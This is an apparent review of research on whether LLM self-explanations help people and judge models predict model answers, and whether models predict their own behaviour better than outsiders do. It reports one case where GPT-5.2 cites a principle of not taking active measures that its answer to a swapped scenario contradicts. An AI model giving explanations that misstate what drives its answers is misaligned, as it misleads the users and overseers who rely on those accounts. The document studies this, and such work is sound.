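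Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, describe two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, and predicts the model's answer to a changed input. The second form is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation that ends with "so the answer is no" reveals the original answer but not the new one.

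*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes a test item in which a model was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and answered no. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone first changed them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A predictor who sees only the first answer must guess the reason for it. The model's explanation cites the different shapes and weights, which suggests that the answer will change to yes. But it also mentions that Oscars are acting awards and that the game would probably damage them. Both would still be true after the change, so even a reader who believes the whole explanation can't be sure of the next answer.

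### Early studies

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Later studies copied their two-phase design, in which participants predict first without explanations and then with them. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to large language models, using a language model to write the follow-up questions. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how convincing people found an explanation and how well it helped them predict. It also warns that participants may rely on their own knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation.

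Chen and colleagues gave an example of a related problem. A model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. Predicting its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. The study also measured accuracy only with explanations, so it couldn't show how much they had contributed.

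### People grew more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth's January 2026 study made the missing comparison by having 28 students predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 yes-or-no questions that take some unstated reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each question had seven follow-ups, three written by language models and four made by a specific kind of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some". The students predicted GPT-4's answer to each follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, both before and after seeing the explanation.

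Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With 100 predictions for each of the seven types in each phase, a two-point gain could easily be chance. Seeing the same questions a second time may also have helped participants. They did worst on follow-ups that changed a condition, like the one about the altered Oscars. On those they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

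The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule that also covered the follow-up. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded from it that the model would call police work dangerous. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether it seems sensible to people, and whether it helps them do something. GPT-4's explanations evidently seemed sensible to people but did little to help them predict its answers.

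Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains look far larger than the human one, but unlike the participants, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 guessed on 77% of the follow-ups without an explanation and on 92% with one. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%, so about 13 of the 15 points gained in that condition came from guessing more often. The judges were also a poor substitute for people, agreeing with them on only about 60% of the questions that both had answered.

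### A larger gain on simpler cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a clearer benefit. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each follow-up was another case from the same collection that differed in at most two features, usually a real record, so predictors rarely needed outside facts. Five language models, some of them among the 18, predicted the answer to every follow-up. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

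normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, corresponding to accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

For each model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so a predictor who trusted the stated principle would have been wrong.

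Part of the remaining error came from random variation in the model's answers, which no one could predict without the seed. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.6%, while a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%. The explanations therefore provided less than half of the achievable improvement, and better information about the model could in principle have provided the rest.

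### Judges that bypass the explanation

A language model acting as a judge may predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had judges predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a judge that always gave the correct profession would score 50%. Judges without explanations, given only the task description and the class names, scored above 70% on several collections. They must therefore have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

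Adding explanations changed few predictions. The gains were small with three of the four judges, and the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another linked it to "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both methods averaged 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the judge couldn't easily solve the task itself, such as telling anger from annoyance.

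Hiding the class names, so that the judge has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", stops it from simply labeling the text, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the class, and it beat all the real methods of the same type. The judges in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

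These results make a judge's raw accuracy almost worthless as a score for explanations. Even the gain over having no explanation needs further controls:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The same questions without an explanation | The judge may already predict well |
| Many cases in which the model is wrong | The judge may be solving the task instead of predicting the model |
| A dummy explanation that only names the label | The score may reward leaked labels |
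| Forced guesses, or separate counts of refusals | The judge may only be guessing more often |
| Another model's explanation of the same answer | Any sensible explanation might help as much |
| Several judges, including people | The result may depend on one judge |

Two of the studies tested whether one model's explanation helps predict another model's answers. In their June study of questions about short passages, Hong and Roth found that a model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, whereas justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions by 24 points for Llama itself and by 18 on average for other models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell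 only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other four families it fell by even less. Most of what a predictor learns from an explanation is therefore about the question, though a small part does seem to be specific to the model that wrote it.

### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider?

That small part raises the possibility that a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model for the second character of its continuation if it were given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without written reasoning, and the experimenters then checked its answer by running the actual prompt at temperature zero.

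They trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Training the second model on more than 10,000 examples hardly improved its predictions. When they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no questions about the change.

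Binder and colleagues suggest that the model partly simulates itself, with early layers working out the continuation and later layers extracting the requested character. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this wouldn't require the model to monitor its own internal states. Whether it does matters little to a forecaster, since a simulation that gives the right answer is a good forecast in both cases.

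*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more damaging objection that two models may differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves.

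Later tests have had conflicting results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, on tasks such as naming a particular word in their next reply. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model would behave if its prompt changed, and each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

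*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. When models were given only an abstract description of the behaviour, their forecasts had almost no correlation with the measurements (0.04). A record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, and the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

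### What the outsider lacks

The outsider in Binder and colleagues' experiment had thousands of examples but not the weights. The examples were enough to predict a general tendency, but they were a poor substitute for the weights in predicting an arbitrary detail, such as the second character of an answer. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" 76.5% of the time, and Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time. A forecaster can learn tendencies like this one by watching the model, and asking the model about itself adds little.

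Having the weights is not enough to predict a model's answers either. Before its training in self-prediction, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time, although the same weights produced both the forecasts and the behaviour. Even after training, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, or to predict how long a reply would be. Random sampling can't explain these failures, because the models wrote the stories and replies at temperature zero. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, but the model had to make its forecast almost at once.
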